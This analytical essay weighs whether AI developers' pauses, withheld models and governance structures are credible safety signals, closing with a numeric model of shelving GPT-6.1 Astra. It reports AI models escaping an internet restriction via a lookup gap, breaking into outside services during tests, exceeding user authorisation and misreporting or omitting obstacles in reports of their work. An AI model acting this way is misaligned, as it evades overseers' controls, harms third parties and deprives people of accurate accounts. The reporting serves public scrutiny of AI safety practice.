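Anthropic's delay looks like a bigger sacrifice in hindsight than it did in 2022, when nobody knew how popular chatbots would become. A signal should be judged by the loss the sender expected when it decided. The sacrifice was clearest in the three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, but a young company might have needed much of that time to prepare a public product anyway. OpenAI had also held GPT-4 back for more than six months of testing. Anthropic did not publicly explain its delay until March 2023, when the delay was ending, so most outsiders had nothing to interpret before then.

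The delay did not commit Anthropic to hold back later models. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of one critic's case against the company. The critic claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, but that it then released Claude 3 Opus and other frontier models.

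OpenAI kept publishing system cards, but so did its competitors. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines system cards and similar reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Publishing one therefore no longer distinguishes these companies, though the contents still might. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes criticism that Anthropic disclosed declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows similar declines.

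OpenAI's other conduct in those years made its documents less persuasive. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company changed the head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, twice in less than a year without publicly announcing either change.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic again held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card but gave access only to selected partners, so that they could repair their software before others had equally good tools for attacking it. Anthropic gave up general sales of a model described in internal documents as its most capable yet.

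Anthropic gave up less than it would have by shelving the model. Partners could still use it, and limiting access to a model said to be too dangerous for the public is also good advertising. A developer can also benefit from using a withheld model internally. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes a later model that Anthropic intended only for its own use and that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. If such a model speeds up the company's research, withholding it may even help the company stay ahead of competitors.

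### OpenAI's August pause

According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which its models also hacked four other services. Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview for a similar reason, but OpenAI slowed development as well as release.

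In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller runs continued, as did some other research under tighter controls. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

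It did give one figure for the continuing cost. Monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Over time, this may cost more than the two weeks did, but outsiders can't easily see whether OpenAI keeps monitoring.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra in early September, less than a month after its warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.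 The delay may have fixed the fault OpenAI was looking for without making the model safer in general.

### OpenAI's September pause

The second pause began after an agent that was supposed to have no internet access during a training run found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved. OpenAI may have lost more from this decision than from the pause, depending on how much training it abandoned.

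OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI alone would judge when it had met this condition. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This implies that OpenAI counted from 20 September, when the agent got out.

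The models now trained without internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They sometimes succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. It announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks the public could not tell that the pause had ended. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

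### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

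OpenAI still had other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the previous week, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the following year.

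The replacement, GPT-6.2, came with tighter default limits on cybersecurity help, which OpenAI admitted would obstruct some legitimate research. It also cost developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have been less willing to wait a second time.

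### Anthropic and Meta

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. A developer may pause because it takes a danger more seriously than others do or because its safeguards are worse, so the pause alone doesn't show that OpenAI had become more careful than Anthropic.

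Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. In a post on 31 August, the company disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations removed an immediate danger, but outsiders cannot find a model's faults if they stop testing it. The halt therefore seems cooperative only if the tests later resumed with better controls.

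Meta's delay is even harder to interpret. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting the industry didn't need a general slowdown. A developer that wants to avoid outside restrictions has a reason to describe any late product as restraint.

### Legal exposure, security, product quality and publicity

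OpenAI had legal reasons to slow Astra down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown, and California law now requires developers to follow their published frameworks. A June federal executive order also asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before release, and OpenAI reportedly limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But neither the order nor the framework obviously required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1.

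The strongest alternative explanation for OpenAI's two pauses is that the company was protecting its own systems. Even a company indifferent to everyone else would not want agents that could break out of its test environments and into its other systems. Such a company would also have closed the gap in the web-address system, but it might have restarted training as soon as the repair worked, without looking for other ways out or abandoning the model. A pause is evidence of cooperativeness only to the extent that it goes beyond the company's own security needs, and outsiders can't measure that without knowing those needs.

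The most plausible rival explanation for the GPT-6.1 decision is that the product wasn't ready. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from acting without permission. Business customers would also object to an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so the decision could have been ordinary quality control.

OpenAI also stood to benefit from favourable publicity. Its newsletter about the August pause, *Pacing our model development*, also promoted the company's proposals for California's safety law and its part in a large data-centre project in Ohio. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have gone if OpenAI had not paused.

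A developer's wish for publicity doesn't show that its signal is false, because cooperators want to be believed too. Toner, who had criticised OpenAI's signals in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

### Corporate structures as tied hands

A developer can end a pause whenever it chooses. A corporate structure could bind the developer for longer if changing that structure required the consent of someone who would lose from the change.

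When OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. The cap would limit investors' profits only if OpenAI became enormously successful, so agreeing to it cost them little at first.

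OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's board. The nonprofit's directors had to agree to the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged it in court, but they accepted it in return for the safety commitments mentioned earlier.

OpenAI stood to lose funding by keeping its promise, whereas a tied-hands commitment is supposed to penalize breaking one. A $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank could have shrunk to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025. The nonprofit received valuable shares in exchange, so the investors gave up something for the change. The public had no vote and lost a promise about who would receive the largest profits.

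The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors, a share designed to grow into a majority of the board. In principle, they could replace directors who neglected safety, even if investors objected. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. If a change required 85% of the votes, for example, holders of just over 15% could block it, so the trust's strength would depend on whether people who wanted to keep the trust held that many votes.

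Anthropic's stock market listing makes this harder to predict, because shares can pass to investors who never chose the company for its safety commitments. The critic summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum doubts that Anthropic's governance would hold up under real pressure. Stockholders would owe no fixed penalty for weakening the trust, though the company might lose employees and customers who valued it. The trustees could also weaken the trust without formally changing it, by appointing directors who never oppose management.

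### Answers to the four questions

The table gives rough answers for each case. "Defector" here means a developer that faces the same incident, test result or investors but cares only about its own interests.

| Act | What it cost | Would a defector have done it too? | Could the developer reverse it? | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays Claude, 2022–23 | Early sales, hard to foresee in 2022 | Less likely after ChatGPT succeeded | Yes, by releasing it | Limited staff, unfinished product |
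| OpenAI publishes GPT-4's system card, 2023 | Staff time and some embarrassment | Probably | No, but later cards could reveal less | Publicity, answering critics in advance |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, 2026 | General sales | Possibly, if partners and internal use were valuable enough | Yes | Legal risk, publicity |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | Probably some of it | Yes, and most work resumed | Security, its own framework |
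| OpenAI's September pause | Up to 11 days of training, and one abandoned model | A shorter pause, probably | The pause, yes; the lost time, no | Security, political pressure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Several weeks of extra sales | Depends on the losses it expected from release | Yes | Unfinished product, legal risk |
| Anthropic halts evaluations and some training | Several weeks of research and outside testing | Probably some of it | Yes | Security, legal risk |
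| Meta delays a Muse model | Delayed sales | Unclear | Yes | Unfinished product, opposition to a slowdown |
| OpenAI caps investors' profits | Nothing until returns were very high | Possibly, to attract staff and donors | Yes, with the nonprofit's agreement and regulators' acceptance | Recruitment |
| Anthropic creates its trust | Some of investors' control | Less likely if the trustees are independent | Yes, with enough stockholders | Recruitment, reputation |

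### GPT-6.1 and the separating condition

Some rough numbers show why the shelving of GPT-6.1 is hard to interpret. Suppose the model would have earned OpenAI an extra $100 million a week, and shelving it delayed those earnings by five weeks, at a cost of $500 million. Suppose also that being seen as a cooperator is worth $100 million to OpenAI, and that releasing the model would have carried a probability *q* of a serious incident costing the company $4 billion and other people $10 billion. Assume for now that the replacement carries no such risk.

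A defector counts only its own losses from an incident, while a cooperator also counts everyone else's. In millions of dollars, their net gains from shelving the model are

defector: 100 − 500 + 4,000*q*

cooperator: 100 − 500 + 14,000*q*.

| Chance of a serious incident | Defector's net gain from shelving | Cooperator's net gain from shelving | Who shelves the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$320 million | −$120 million | Neither |
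| 5% | −$200 million | $300 million | Only the cooperator |
| 12% | $80 million | $1,280 million | Both |

The decision separates the two types only if *q* is between about 3% and 10%. Above 10%, a defector would also shelve the model, to protect itself. So the more dangerous a model appears to its developer, the less others can infer about the developer's character from its decision to shelve it. Stricter liability has a similar effect. If an incident cost the company $8 billion instead of $4 billion, a defector would shelve the model whenever *q* exceeded 5%. The public would be safer but would learn less about the developer from that decision.

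The delay is also less worthwhile if the replacement has faults of its own. If GPT-6.2 removed only half the risk, both limits would double, to about 6% and 20%, and even the cooperator would not find the delay worthwhile at a 5% chance of an incident.

Outsiders can estimate the length of the delay from the release dates and reasonably guess the lost sales. They have much less evidence about *q*, which depends on how often and how seriously the model misbehaved and how well OpenAI's other safeguards would have contained it. With these numbers, raising *q* from 5% to 12% is enough to turn a sacrifice that only a cooperator would make into one that any developer would make. An independent evaluator who had seen the failed tests could narrow the range of plausible values for *q*.
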